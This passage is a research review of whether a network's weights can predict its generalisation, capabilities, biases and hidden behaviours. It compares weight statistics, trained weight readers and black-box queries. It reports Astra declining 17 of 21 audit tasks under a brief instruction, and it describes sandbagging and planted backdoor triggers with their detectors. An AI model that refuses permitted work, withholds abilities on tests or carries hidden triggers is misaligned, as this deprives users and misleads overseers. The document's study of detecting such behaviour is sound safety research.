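Four of the contest's organisers had already published a much larger study, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), which trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and tested over 40 complexity measures. Its main experiment varied seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, width and weight decay, which penalises large weights). Every combination of three values for each setting made 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. The researchers stopped training each network at the same training loss, because otherwise the loss alone would have predicted a good deal about generalisation. Nearly all the networks got more than 99% of their training images right, so differences in the generalisation gap were mostly differences in test error.

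To deal with confounding, they compared networks that differed in only one setting. They calculated tau within each of these small groups, averaged the results for each setting to get ψᵢ, and then averaged over the seven settings:

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

One example is a measure that reflects a network's depth perfectly and is otherwise random. Its tau across all the networks is 0.362, which seems fairly high, but its Ψ is only 0.11.

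| Measure | Needed besides the final weights | Tau over all networks | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | Nothing | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Overall norm of the weights | Nothing | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | Nothing | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Distance from the starting weights | Starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Best sharpness measure | Training data | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random error of 2 points | Held-out data | 0.714 | 0.487 |

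Here a positive value means that the measure was higher for networks that generalised worse, as intended. The path norm did best among the measures that need only the weights. It multiplies the squared weights along each route from an input to an output and adds up the products. In the nine-weight network, ignoring the biases, the two routes through unit A give 1 each and the two through unit B give 4 each, so the total is 10. Doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the total unchanged.

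The sharpness measure in the table is based on how far the weights can move before the network gets 10% of its training images wrong. It had the highest Ψ but, like other sharpness measures, it needs data. So do some other measures, such as the margin, which is how far the network's output score for the right answer exceeds the next highest score.

The last row shows how well a test with a random error of 2 points would rank the networks. Testing a network on 500 held-out images gives about that much error if the network is right 70% of the time. Such a test would have ranked the networks much better than the path norm did.

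A bound based on the layers' spectral norms had a tau of −0.537, so networks with higher values tended to generalise better, the opposite of what the bound suggests. Jiang and colleagues found that most of its predictive power came from reflecting the network's depth, which anyone can find by counting the layers. If the relationship were stable, an analyst could still use the bound by treating higher values as a sign of better generalisation.

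### Average success and worst-case failure

A measure with a low average error can still fail completely on some kinds of comparison. If it always ranks the better network higher in nine kinds of comparison and always ranks it lower in a tenth kind, its average error across the ten kinds is only 10%, but it will be wrong every time for anyone whose models fall into the tenth kind.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued that researchers should judge a measure of generalization by its worst result (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). They tested 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. In each comparison they changed one setting, for example from two layers to three, trained ten networks with each value, and checked whether the measure correctly predicted the direction of change in generalization. They left out comparisons in which the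 real difference was too small to distinguish from noise. Each measure had at least one comparison in which it was wrong every time.

Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some based on the Frobenius norm rose with more data when the networks were small and shallow. The effect of changing depth was much harder to predict, and on CIFAR-10 no measure did much better than chance on average. The effect of width was hard to predict partly because it was so small. Of 4,000 comparisons that changed the width, only 328 showed a difference larger than the noise.

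Judging measures by their worst result is severe, because a useful measure will probably fail somewhere in so many comparisons. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a theory can be useful within limits, and they found measures that were quite reliable in 90% of the comparisons on SVHN alone. But this helps an analyst only if they know that a new model falls within those limits.

A simple classifier illustrates why a measure can work for one set of models and fail for another. A linear classifier separates two classes with a straight boundary, and multiplying all its weights by ten doesn't move the boundary, so the size of the weights (their norm) has no effect on the error. Some training methods, however, choose the smallest weights that keep every training example at a required distance from the boundary. With these methods, small weights indicate widely separated classes, which usually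 means few errors on new data. The norm is therefore a good predictor of error only for classifiers trained in this way.

### Why no measure can work everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on estimating a network's error from the trained network and its training data. If the network is overparameterised, which roughly means that it has far more weights than training examples, no such estimate can be accurate for every training method and every kind of data.

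The nine-weight network shows that a model's weights and training data don't always determine its accuracy. Suppose it was trained on three examples, with answer 0 for the input (0, 0) and answer 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network gets all three right and gives 0 for (1, 1). Its accuracy over all four inputs is 100% if the true rule is "exactly one input is on", but 75% if the rule is "at least one input is on", because the correct answer for (1, 1) is then 1. The weights and training data are the same in both cases, so any estimate based only on them must also be the same, and it will be wrong in at least one case.

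The formal result uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a type of network can label in every possible way. If the training set is no more than half that size, every estimate will sometimes be off by about 12.5 percentage points or more, and this happens for at least 49% of the combinations of training method and data that the theorem covers. In a second result, Gastpar and colleagues let the estimate also depend on the training method. They found that if a method learns certain rich sets of rules well, its error can't always be easy to estimate.

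Researchers disagree about which published measures these theorems cover. Gastpar and colleagues include those based on the spectral, Frobenius and path norms, but they acknowledge that other views have merit. The theorems don't cover a test on held-out data, because it brings in new information about the right answers. They also don't rule out a measure that is accurate for ordinary training on natural data, which is all that supporters of weight statistics claim. But they show that a measure needs some restriction of this kind to be accurate, so anyone applying one to an unfamiliar model has to argue that the restriction still holds.

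### Small changes in the recipe

More recent experiments suggest that the restriction may have to be very narrow. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. Changing only the optimiser or the learning rate barely affected test error, but it enormously changed the path norm, which had done best among the weights-only measures in the table above.

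Using SGD with momentum, a common optimiser, the path norm was around 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the training set grew. Using Adam, another common optimiser, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no steady trend. When Zhang and Louis cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, the path norm rose to between 100,000 and a million for small training sets, then fell by a factor of about 10,000 as they added data. An analyst who based their expectations of the path norm on one training setup would have been badly wrong about networks from another.

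The path norm also kept changing after the networks had learned all their training images. Under Adam it rose from about 0.01 to about 1, while under SGD it slowly declined. Zhang and Louis suggest that further training can scale up a network's scores without changing its answers, and that Adam does this more than SGD. They also prove that, for some networks, two schedules of learning rate and weight decay produce the same function at every step, even though the weights grow far larger in one run than in the other.

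A measure that changes less with the training recipe can still fail to reflect how difficult the data is. Zhang and Louis tested a well-regarded measure from a branch of theory called PAC-Bayes, which depends partly on how much random disturbance the weights can tolerate. It gave almost the same values for networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although their error rates were very different. Another measure, the probability that a random set of weights would fit the training examples, did track the difficulty of the data. But it requires those examples and doesn't use the trained weights, so it can't show whether one training run went better than another.

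### Larger networks in five phases

Most of these studies used a narrow range of networks. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader population of about 2,500 models, each with 11,000 to 900 million weights. Ten of its twelve collections contain image classifiers, one contains GPT-2-type language models, and one contains networks that solve a physics equation.

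In each collection, Schürholt and colleagues varied load and temperature. Load is the amount or difficulty of the data relative to the size of the model, and they usually changed it by making the model wider or narrower. Temperature is the noisiness of training, which they changed through the batch size or learning rate. Earlier work had found that different combinations of the two put models into five phases: too small and poorly fitted, poorly fitted, too small, overfitted, and generalising well. The researchers covered all five to ensure that their models differed in kind as well as in score.

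They then repeated the approach of Unterthiner and colleagues on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11.7 million weights at its standard width, using a linear formula to predict several properties of unseen networks. The R² values were:

| Images | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Similarity between runs | Sharpness | Connection between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
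| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.79 | −2.93 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

"Similarity between runs" is how alike the outputs are when researchers train the same design from different random starting weights. "Connection between runs" is whether a path of low error joins the two sets of trained weights. Both properties belong to pairs of networks, so it is surprising that one network's weights predict them at all. But on CIFAR-100, predictions of connection had almost four times the squared error of guessing the average.

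Accuracy was fairly predictable for three of the four image collections, so the early results were not limited to tiny networks. It is unclear why accuracy was so much harder to predict for CIFAR-10. Its networks may have had more similar accuracies, which would lower R².

These results don't show that the formula would work on an unfamiliar family, because each R² was measured on other ResNet-18s trained on the same images. The formula may also have been detecting each network's width and batch size, since the researchers varied those settings to make the networks differ. A natural baseline would use only width and batch size, but the table doesn't include one. The researchers also trained three networks with each combination of settings. If the split put some of the three in the fitting set and others in the test set, the formula was tested on near-copies of networks it had been fitted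 to. Unterthiner and colleagues took care to avoid this overlap.

All five phases appeared in every type of model, but their boundaries moved, and the transformers had a sharp boundary that the ResNets and physics networks lacked. The relationship between sharpness and performance even reversed. Good image classifiers tended to have low sharpness, while the best physics networks had high sharpness. Schürholt and colleagues suggest that networks trained with low learning rates on the physics problem may get stuck in flat but poor solutions. A predictor that had learned from image classifiers to favor low sharpness would have ranked the physics networks incorrectly.

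### Unseen architectures

Kozyra and Bronstein avoided one of these problems by ranking networks only against others with the same architecture, so their weight-reading network could not raise its score by predicting that larger models do better. Its tau of 0.75 on unseen, larger architectures is among the best evidence that such a network can work on unfamiliar designs.

Their comparisons also show that a researcher who chooses a reader by its results on similar models can pick the one that does worse on unfamiliar models. When they removed the labels that identify what kind of operation each weight belongs to, the squared error of a small version of their reader fell slightly on architectures of familiar size, from 0.28 to 0.27, but rose on larger ones, from 0.54 to 0.75. Similarly, of two versions of an older graph reader, the one with the lower error on familiar sizes had the higher error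 on larger architectures.

All these architectures were transformers from one family, trained on the same pictures for the same task. Kozyra and Bronstein have not tested whether their reader works on other families or tasks, and they warn that such predictions can be unreliable outside the conditions researchers have tested.

### Too few frontier models

A researcher can train thousands of small networks, but not thousands of frontier language models (the most capable at a given time). Only a few developers build frontier models, and their training recipes differ in many ways at once. Most of these models also have private weights, so even a developer has little besides its own models to learn from.

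With so few examples, almost any statistic can appear to work. A linear formula with 56 layer statistics can reproduce the scores of 20 models exactly, even if the scores are random numbers. Trying many statistics one at a time causes a similar problem. If 28 unrelated statistics each have a 5% chance of closely matching the ranking of six models by luck, there is a 76% chance that at least one will.

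Public repositories contain many more language models, but most are descendants of a few base models. Like the questions about a shared passage in Miller's analysis, they are not independent. If n models come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two models in the same family, the effective number of independent examples is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 1,000 models come from five families of 200, with a correlation of 0.9 within each family, the effective sample size is only about 5.6. Saving more versions from one training run adds little to it, because they share a training recipe.

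*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses such family resemblances to predict a new model's benchmark scores. The method compares the model's eigenvalue patterns with those of models whose scores are known, finds the most similar ones, and averages their scores, giving more weight to closer matches. Suppose the two nearest models have similarities of 0.98 and 0.90 and scores of 70 and 40. Each weight is 1 divided by the distance (1 minus the similarity), so the weights are 50 and 10 and the prediction is 65.

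Averaging the scores of a model's nearest neighbours could be a sensible way to assess an undocumented descendant of a known model, because those neighbours are probably its relatives. But an average can't exceed the highest score that goes into it, so the method must underestimate a new frontier model that is better than every model in the comparison pool.

Schürholt and colleagues argue that the phases found in small GPT-2 models, which describe how well training suited the model and its data, should carry over to much larger models if the amount of training data grows accordingly. They base this on scaling laws, which relate a model's size to the amount of training data that makes the best use of computing power. This may well be true of the phases, and it gives some reason to think that small models can stand in for large ones. It is less helpful for predicting whether a model can write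 a browser exploit, because none of the 264 small models in their language collection could do that, so none could serve as a positive example.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would begin with the researchers publishing their predictions before anyone measures the new models. They would specify the exact statistic or trained reader, the capability and set-up it applies to, and the predicted scores. They would also have to say whether a high value of the statistic is good or bad, because an analyst who could choose the direction afterwards might count opposite trends as successes. The spectral norm, for example, had opposite trends in the two parts of the NeurIPS contest.

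The test models would come from families not used to build the predictor. Holding out a family means excluding the base model, all its descendants and, preferably, any model trained on their outputs. The researchers would report results for each family separately, since a good average could hide a complete failure on one family.

The predictor would also have to beat a simple formula based on the number of weights and the amount of computation used in training. For standard language models, a common approximation is

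training computation ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.

Training a model with 7 billion weights takes about 4.2 × 10²² operations on one trillion tokens and about 6.3 × 10²³ on 15 trillion. The two resulting models have the same number of weights but can be distinguished by the amount of computation used to train them. If a developer publishes the weights but keeps the amount of training secret, a statistic that recovers it from the weights would be useful, though it would measure training rather than a particular skill.

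The gain over this baseline can be expressed as

1 − (sum of squared errors using the weights) / (sum of squared errors of the baseline).

If the baseline is typically off by 6 points and the weights-only method by 5, the gain is 31%. If the weights-only method is typically off by 6.5 points, the gain is −17%, and the analyst would make better predictions using the baseline.

Researchers could make the test more demanding with matched pairs. They might train two models of the same size with the same amount of computation, with more mathematics in one model's training data and more French in the other's, then use the predictor to identify which is better at each subject. The baseline would give both models the same score, so it couldn't explain a correct prediction. The researchers would still need to measure both skills, since the training data is only a rough guide to them.

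Such pairs are affordable for small models. For frontier models, a developer could instead record a prediction from the weights of each new base model before testing it. If the weights-only method were no better than the baseline, it would still have the smaller error about half the time, so the probability of it having the smaller error on all of five models would be about 1 in 32. A developer that trained two new base models a year would need two and a half years to make even five comparisons.

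## Whether seeing the weights adds anything to running the model

Anyone who has a model's weights can usually also run the model. If they could learn just as much by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs, even a weights-only method that worked on unfamiliar models could be redundant. Testing this requires an experiment that keeps the analyst and the models the same and varies only the analyst's type of access.

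The MIT study of GPT-6 Astra was not such an experiment, and critics soon objected that it blurred the difference between reading the weights and running the model. Goworek and colleagues report Matthew Honnibal's point that "natively reading weights" covered very different set-ups. Only three experiments used raw weights alone. In the work on Qwen, Astra could also run the model, so its success there may owe more to experimenting than to reading. Pyke found that Qwen's improvement in maths shrinks sharply under other settings for choosing tokens. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) cites C. Singh's criticism that reading raw weights helped little in predicting what an edit to them would do. Liu and Yang then tested the conditions separately.

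### One language model with three kinds of access

Liu and Yang trained small networks to predict whether a patient with bleeding around the brain would die within a month. They simulated all the patients, so they knew what there was to find. Most of the networks had 20 inputs, which were ten clinical facts, such as age and hypertension, and ten invented laboratory values between 0 and 10. The researchers planted at most one relationship in the data for each network. One was a threshold, which added

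0.9 × max(l₃ − 6, 0)

to the log-odds of death (the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving), so the third laboratory value mattered only above 6. The other was an interaction,

1.6 × σ(l₅) × σ(l₈), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5))),

which raised the risk only when the fifth and eighth values were both high. Control networks had neither. Because the laboratory values had no names, Astra couldn't use medical knowledge to guess which ones mattered.

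Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. It succeeded if its formula showed the planted relationship in the right direction and at least half as strongly as the network did. In one condition, Astra had the weights in its prompt and no tools. In another, it had a Python calculator loaded with the weights and a function that ran the network. In the last, it had the calculator and the function but not the weights.

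| Weights in the network | Weights in the prompt, no tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With a calculator, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one, and it raised no false alarms in the 21 runs on control networks. In 18 of these 60 runs, Astra had only predictions to work from, and 12 of those 18 were on networks with a planted relationship. In those 12, the strength of the relationship in its formulas was 0.97 to 1.10 times the true value, compared with 0.85 to 1.11 times in the runs with weights.

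Without tools, Astra could read small networks properly. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two 105-weight networks and reversed the signs of half the units. This changes the list of weights but not the function, because the networks' activation function, tanh, gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs. Astra still found the same relationships at almost the same strengths.

On the larger networks, it sometimes wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned. It then worked out how the prediction changed around one average patient and assumed that the same slopes held everywhere, which is a bad assumption for the planted interaction. At the midpoint, where both values are 5, the formula above rises by 0.4 for each unit of either value. A straight-line formula with those slopes contains no interaction and implies that one laboratory value can change the log-odds by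 4 over its full range, although the interaction never adds more than 1.6. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a similar limit in a language model trained to read weights, which couldn't learn to chain several multiplications and activation functions in one forward pass.

### Finding a biased group

Liu and Yang also tested whether Astra could find a hidden bias. They trained a 209-weight network on records that understated the deaths of women farmers over 65, who were about 4% of patients. The network underestimated these women's risk by 1.6 in log-odds, so a patient whose risk should have been 30% would get about 8%.

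With the calculator, Astra identified the group almost perfectly in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. In six runs on an unbiased network, it raised one false alarm, in a run with the weights.

A script that could only query the network found the group in under a second. It fitted a model in which each input had a separate effect, then searched for combinations of inputs where the network departed from that model. With nine yes-or-no inputs, there are only 834 ways to combine up to three conditions, before adding an age limit. The script put the age limit at 70 instead of 65, so only 53% of the patients in either the true group or the reported one were in both. Two other OpenAI models made the same mistake even with the weights and the calculator. But Liu and Yang designed the script knowing what form the bias took, whereas Astra had to decide what to look for.

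The wording of the instructions mattered more than access to the weights. With a one-sentence general instruction and no tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. When a longer instruction told it to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, it did not refuse in any of the 24 runs.

Repairing the bias was the only task that required the weights. The researchers asked for an increase of 1.6 in the group's log-odds and no change for anyone else. With the calculator, Astra raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 but shifted other patients' by 0.2 on average. A script raised the group's by 1.51 and shifted other patients' by an average of 0.13.

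The experiment couldn't have shown much advantage for the weights, because Astra did nearly perfectly on the reading task with either calculator. Astra could also run the network in both conditions, so it may have ignored the weights when it had them. Liu and Yang tested only whether weights add anything to queries. The prompts in *Same Fix, Different Weights* let the analyst compute with the weights but not run the network or any of its layers. That condition would have to be tried on the clinical networks to show whether weights can replace queries.

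### Why queries were enough

The clinical networks are easy to query because they have few inputs and respond smoothly to them. A tester can check whether each of the ten laboratory values has an effect, whether that effect is nonlinear, and whether any two values interact. These are the same 10 + 10 + 45 = 65 checks that Liu and Yang used to count Astra's false claims. With the other inputs fixed, three settings of each value and four combinations of each pair come to 210 queries. On the largest network, these take about 8 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Even on the 3,457-weight network, Astra would have to do about 700,000 multiplications without a calculator to run the same queries.

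Smoothness lets the tester estimate the model's output for untested inputs. If the predicted risk is almost the same at laboratory values of 7 and 8, it is probably about the same at 7.5. A network could in principle have a narrow spike there, but training on 20,000 patients whose risks vary smoothly is unlikely to produce one.

Language models don't have these advantages. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to test, and changing one token can change the answer completely. A random sample of questions measures performance on common tasks well, but it is likely to miss a response that only one prompt in a billion brings out. If seeing the weights helps, it is most likely to help with such rare behaviour.

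But rare behaviour that queries may miss in a large model may also be hard to find in its weights. Reading weights without tools was already unreliable at 3,457 weights, and language models have billions. Finding the input that triggers the behaviour is also the kind of problem that Sälzer and Lange proved hard in the worst case.

### What 150 queries can find

Liu and Yang's calculator allowed a very large number of queries. Each call could run code for up to a minute, long enough to run a small network on hundreds of thousands of patients, and Astra typically made 7 to 15 calls per run. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) set a much lower limit on queries in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*.

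Their networks use eight numbers to screen requests for radiotherapy plans, and should refer a request to a physicist if it breaks any of four rules. A request breaks one of these rules if it sets a lower limit on the spinal cord's radiation dose than the patient's anatomy allows. The main networks had 433 weights each, and the researchers used the training data to plant a flaw in 18 of these networks. Twelve learned to ignore a rule because, during training, it never applied unless another rule did too. Three learned a spinal-cord threshold that was off by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. The other three were trained with a hidden trigger, so that they would approve requests with a missing structure, instead of referring them, whenever the region to be irradiated measured between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

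Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the weights, with no tools. It found the flaw in all 15 networks with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, and in one of the three with a trigger. In a separate test on fewer networks, it did not have the weights but could send each network up to three batches of 50 requests and see the scores. It found the flaw in all five networks with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, and again in one of three with a trigger. Querying took two to three minutes per network, while reading the weights took from several minutes to tens of minutes.

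Liu and Yang say that limited queries did worse than reading the weights in this study. The detection results don't support that, and Nusrat and Nusrat themselves consider testing the better way to detect these flaws. Reading the weights did seem to produce more exact descriptions. In follow-up tests, the researchers confirmed 32 of the 38 claims that language models had made from weights, but only 5 of the 11 that Opus had made from queries, with another 5 partly right. Even this comparison is rough, because the two sets of claims came from different mixtures of networks.

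The shifted threshold shows how weights can save queries. Suppose a hidden unit compares the spinal-cord limit with the lowest achievable dose, using weights of −w and w and a bias of b. With the scaling that Nusrat and Nusrat used, it switches on when the limit is more than

−10b / w

gray too low. If w is 2 and b is −0.5, the threshold is 2.5 gray. Reading it takes one division, whereas a tester who keeps halving a range of 20 gray needs eight queries to find it to within 0.1. But eight queries cost almost nothing, so the saving is of little practical value.

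Finding a trigger takes more queries because it affects few inputs. In the test data, a fifth of the requests had a missing structure and the volumes ran evenly from 80 to 400 cubic centimetres, so about 1 request in 400 fell within the trigger's range. A random set of 150 requests has a 31% chance of including such a request. Opus chose its own requests, and 80 evenly spaced volumes would have been enough if the input to vary were already known. If a trigger required two measurements to fall in ranges this narrow, covering every combination would take 6,400 queries. Three measurements would take 512,000, which is still manageable with Liu and Yang's calculator but far beyond a limit of 150.

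With enough queries, Nusrat and Nusrat separated every flawed network from every healthy one by comparing each network's decisions with the rules on 399,528 requests outside the trigger's range. The healthy networks made at most 3 errors, the ones with triggers made 354 to 473, and the other flawed networks made over 10,000. Running all 21 networks took 0.4 seconds. This test detected the networks with triggers only because they had also learned some errors outside the intended range.

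Opus had much more trouble confirming from the weights that a network was healthy. It cleared two of five healthy networks on its own and a third, tentatively, when the researchers forced it to answer. It reported a nonexistent flaw in the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Anyone trying to show that a much larger model lacks a dangerous capability would face the same difficulty. The test against the rules is also limited, because someone has to write the correct behaviour as code.

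### Why auditors ask for weights

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with white-box access can attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further. These are good reasons to give auditors the weights, but most of them involve running the model in new ways.

Stronger attacks depend mainly on gradients. Suppose an auditor is looking for 20 tokens that make a model give a forbidden answer when added to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million ways to change one of the 20 tokens, and an auditor who can only query the model would have to run it on each one. With gradients, the auditor can roughly estimate the effect of all million changes using about as much compute as three forward passes, then run the model on only the most promising ones.

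Much interpretability research also requires running the model, because the researcher records its internal states as it processes text. So does further training, which alternates between running the model on examples and changing its weights. Some narrower parts of an audit need only the weights, such as working out what an attention head copies, as Elhage and colleagues did, or comparing two versions of a model to see which layers changed.

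An auditor could therefore do most of what Casper and colleagues want without seeing the weights, through a secure interface that supplied gradients and internal states and allowed further training. The argument for deeper access is strong even if nobody learns to read weights well, but it provides little evidence that an auditor would learn more from a weights-only estimate than from a test.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because auditors can query any kind of model and the results match how the system would behave in practice. That match is guaranteed only for the inputs the auditor tries, so the argument supports black-box access as a minimum but doesn't refute Casper and colleagues. Liu and Yang conclude that an audit like theirs would not require a company to disclose its weights. That seems right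 for a network with 11 named inputs, but for a language model it depends on whether the auditor cares about common or rare behaviour.

### A comparison that could settle the matter

Researchers could extend Liu and Yang's design to models with too many possible inputs to test them all. The same analyst, human or machine, would study the same models with queries alone, with queries and weights, and with weights alone. In the weights-only condition, software like Marasini and colleagues' could block forward passes. Each condition would allow the same total computation, including the analyst's own, because the computation a language model uses in an hour of studying weights could instead run a great many queries.

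The models would have to learn some rare behaviours through ordinary training, because rules that someone writes directly into weights are unusually easy to read. Researchers would also have to check what each model had learned. For example, one of Nusrat and Nusrat's trigger networks failed 99.2% of the time within the trigger's range when none of the patient's jawbone lay in the irradiated region, but only 1.6% of the time otherwise. Control models without the rare behaviour would show how often the analyst raised false alarms.

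Suppose each model has one billion weights and the budget is 10^18 arithmetic operations. A prompt of 100 tokens takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, so the budget allows about 5 million prompts. Random testing would produce a one-in-a-million behaviour about five times on average, but would have only a 0.5% chance of producing a one-in-a-billion behaviour at all. An analyst who chose prompts cleverly might do much better, so the condition with queries alone would have to let analysts choose their prompts.

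If analysts with the weights still found the rarest behaviours more often than those without, and raised no more false alarms on the controls, access to the weights would have helped. Testing analysts who had gradients but couldn't see the weights would show whether the advantage came from reading the weights or from searching for prompts more efficiently.

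## Whether weights reveal abilities that behaviour hides

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it can do more than it showed in testing. If it can, repeating the test may only produce the same low score. The strongest reason to want an estimate that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour is that the weights determine how it would respond to every prompt, including those nobody has tried.

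Suppose four language models each score 5% on a Portuguese translation test. The first can translate well, but the testers' prompt fails to elicit the ability. The second translates well for ordinary users but withholds the ability when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The third learned to translate, but its developer later trained it to stop, which suppressed the ability but may have left much of it intact. The fourth never learned any Portuguese, so the ability is absent.

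If capability is defined by internal computation, the first three models can translate. A weights-only method that could pick out the fourth would be very useful, but the language models in *WeightBench* did no better than guessing at telling blocked abilities from missing ones.

Most research on hidden behaviour addresses the related problem of detecting behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in a model. A planted behaviour, also called a backdoor or Trojan, appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests miss it because the testers don't know the trigger. But a planted behaviour may require no skill, such as printing one fixed word, so a detector could find every planted behaviour and still miss a hidden ability.

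### A language model trained to find faults

*Weight Oracles* tests whether a language model can learn to read another network's weights well enough to find planted behaviour. The language model is Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 3 billion weights. It examines one-layer transformers that take four tokens and assign them to one of ten classes. Each transformer has about 2,000 weights, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers. The researchers convert each row of a weight matrix directly into an input for Qwen, rather than printing the weights as text, and add a label that identifies the matrix.

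The researchers first trained the reader to predict these small networks' outputs from their weights and an input. When it simulated a whole feed-forward block in one pass, its accuracy stuck at 45%. The block adds its result to its own input, and a predictor that used only that input and ignored the weights would have scored 45.1%. The reader had apparently learned to ignore the weights too.

The researchers then split the work between the reader and ordinary code. For each input, the reader ran five times, once for each multiplication by a weight matrix, and the code did the remaining steps. Together they predicted the answers of unseen networks with 99% accuracy. This procedure is a forward pass done in an unusual way, and a calculator could do the same multiplications exactly. The result is good evidence that a language model can learn to calculate with weights it receives as input, but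 it doesn't count as a weights-only estimate.

The second experiment does address this question. The researchers trained the reader to answer 17 fixed questions about small networks, such as whether a network had dead units. Many of the roughly 4,400 training networks had deliberate but harmless faults, such as dead units, added noise or unusually strong attention weights, but none had a planted behaviour. The researchers then asked the reader 13 questions about each of 100 new networks, half of which had a planted behaviour, and combined the answers into a suspicion score.

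The reader detected one kind of planted behaviour with an AUROC of 0.93, averaged over five runs. At the setting where it caught 94% of the affected networks, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 1 in 100 networks in a repository had the planted behaviour, about 95% of the reader's warnings would be false alarms.

On a mixed set with four kinds of planted behaviour, the AUROC fell to 0.81. The researchers compared the reader with a statistic they had designed by hand that measures the strength of one pathway through the attention layer.

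| Kind of planted behaviour | Hand-designed statistic | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| B, designed to evade such statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The statistic did slightly better than the reader on kind A, which strongly affects the pathway the statistic measures, but no better than guessing on kinds C and D. The reader did fairly well on all four kinds. An auditor doesn't know which kind to expect, so the reader's consistency is probably more useful than the statistic's higher best score. However, if the mixed set also had 50 affected networks, the result for each kind depends on only about a dozen of them.

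The planted behaviours, though unseen in training, also resembled one of the harmless faults in the training set, a shortcut that made a network favour one class whenever a certain token appeared. *Weight Oracles* calls this shortcut the closest thing in the training set to a planted behaviour. A simple linear formula applied to the reader's early layers reached an AUROC of 0.88, so the later layers may have added little. The researchers didn't test whether a much smaller detector, trained on the same faults, would have done as well.

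Learning to simulate networks didn't help much with finding faults in them. When the researchers started the second experiment from the reader that had learned to simulate, the AUROC on the mixed set was 0.73 instead of 0.81. The simulation training raised the AUROC for kind A to 0.97 but reduced it for kind D to 0.50, the same as guessing. Noticing that weights look odd seems to be largely a separate skill from calculating with them.

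The reader detects signs that something is wrong with a network, but it can't identify the trigger because it isn't given the table that maps tokens to numbers. The researchers also expect their way of feeding in weights to become too computationally demanding beyond a few million weights, far fewer than any useful language model has.

### Detectors that learn from known cases

Simpler detectors had already done well when researchers could train them on examples of planted behaviour. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear formula to the weights of models they knew to be clean or tampered with. They used only the 1,000 weights that individually best separated the two groups. When the models shared a base model, the researchers first subtracted its weights, as Shin and colleagues later did.

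Sorting the weights within each part of a network by size removes the effect of the order of the hidden units. In a 2022 contest with models trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for models that read handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for models that read traffic signs. Sorting discards the position of each weight, so these results relied on much the same kind of information as the layer statistics of Unterthiner and colleagues.

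Huster and colleagues also entered six rounds of TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting planted behaviour. Their AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 in five rounds, but 0.52 in the sixth, where the test models had different triggers and came from a different distribution than the training models. The only entry to exceed 0.8 in that round reached 0.93 by reconstructing the trigger, which involves running the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.76 on a hard object-detection round for a reader that respects permutation symmetry, but this reader worked from statistics about the model's mistakes, so it wasn't weights-only.

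Huster and colleagues suspect that planted behaviour is harder to find in a model with spare capacity, because the model can learn it with less visible change. Their detector did better on the simpler models in the hardest task from a round of language problems. If they are right, detection may get harder as models grow.

Recent work has concentrated on adapters, which people often download from strangers. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, or 20 numbers per adapter. One statistic is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. For singular values of 6, 1 and 1, it is 75%. The researchers expected it to be high in tampered adapters, because a simple planted rule may change the weights mainly in one direction.

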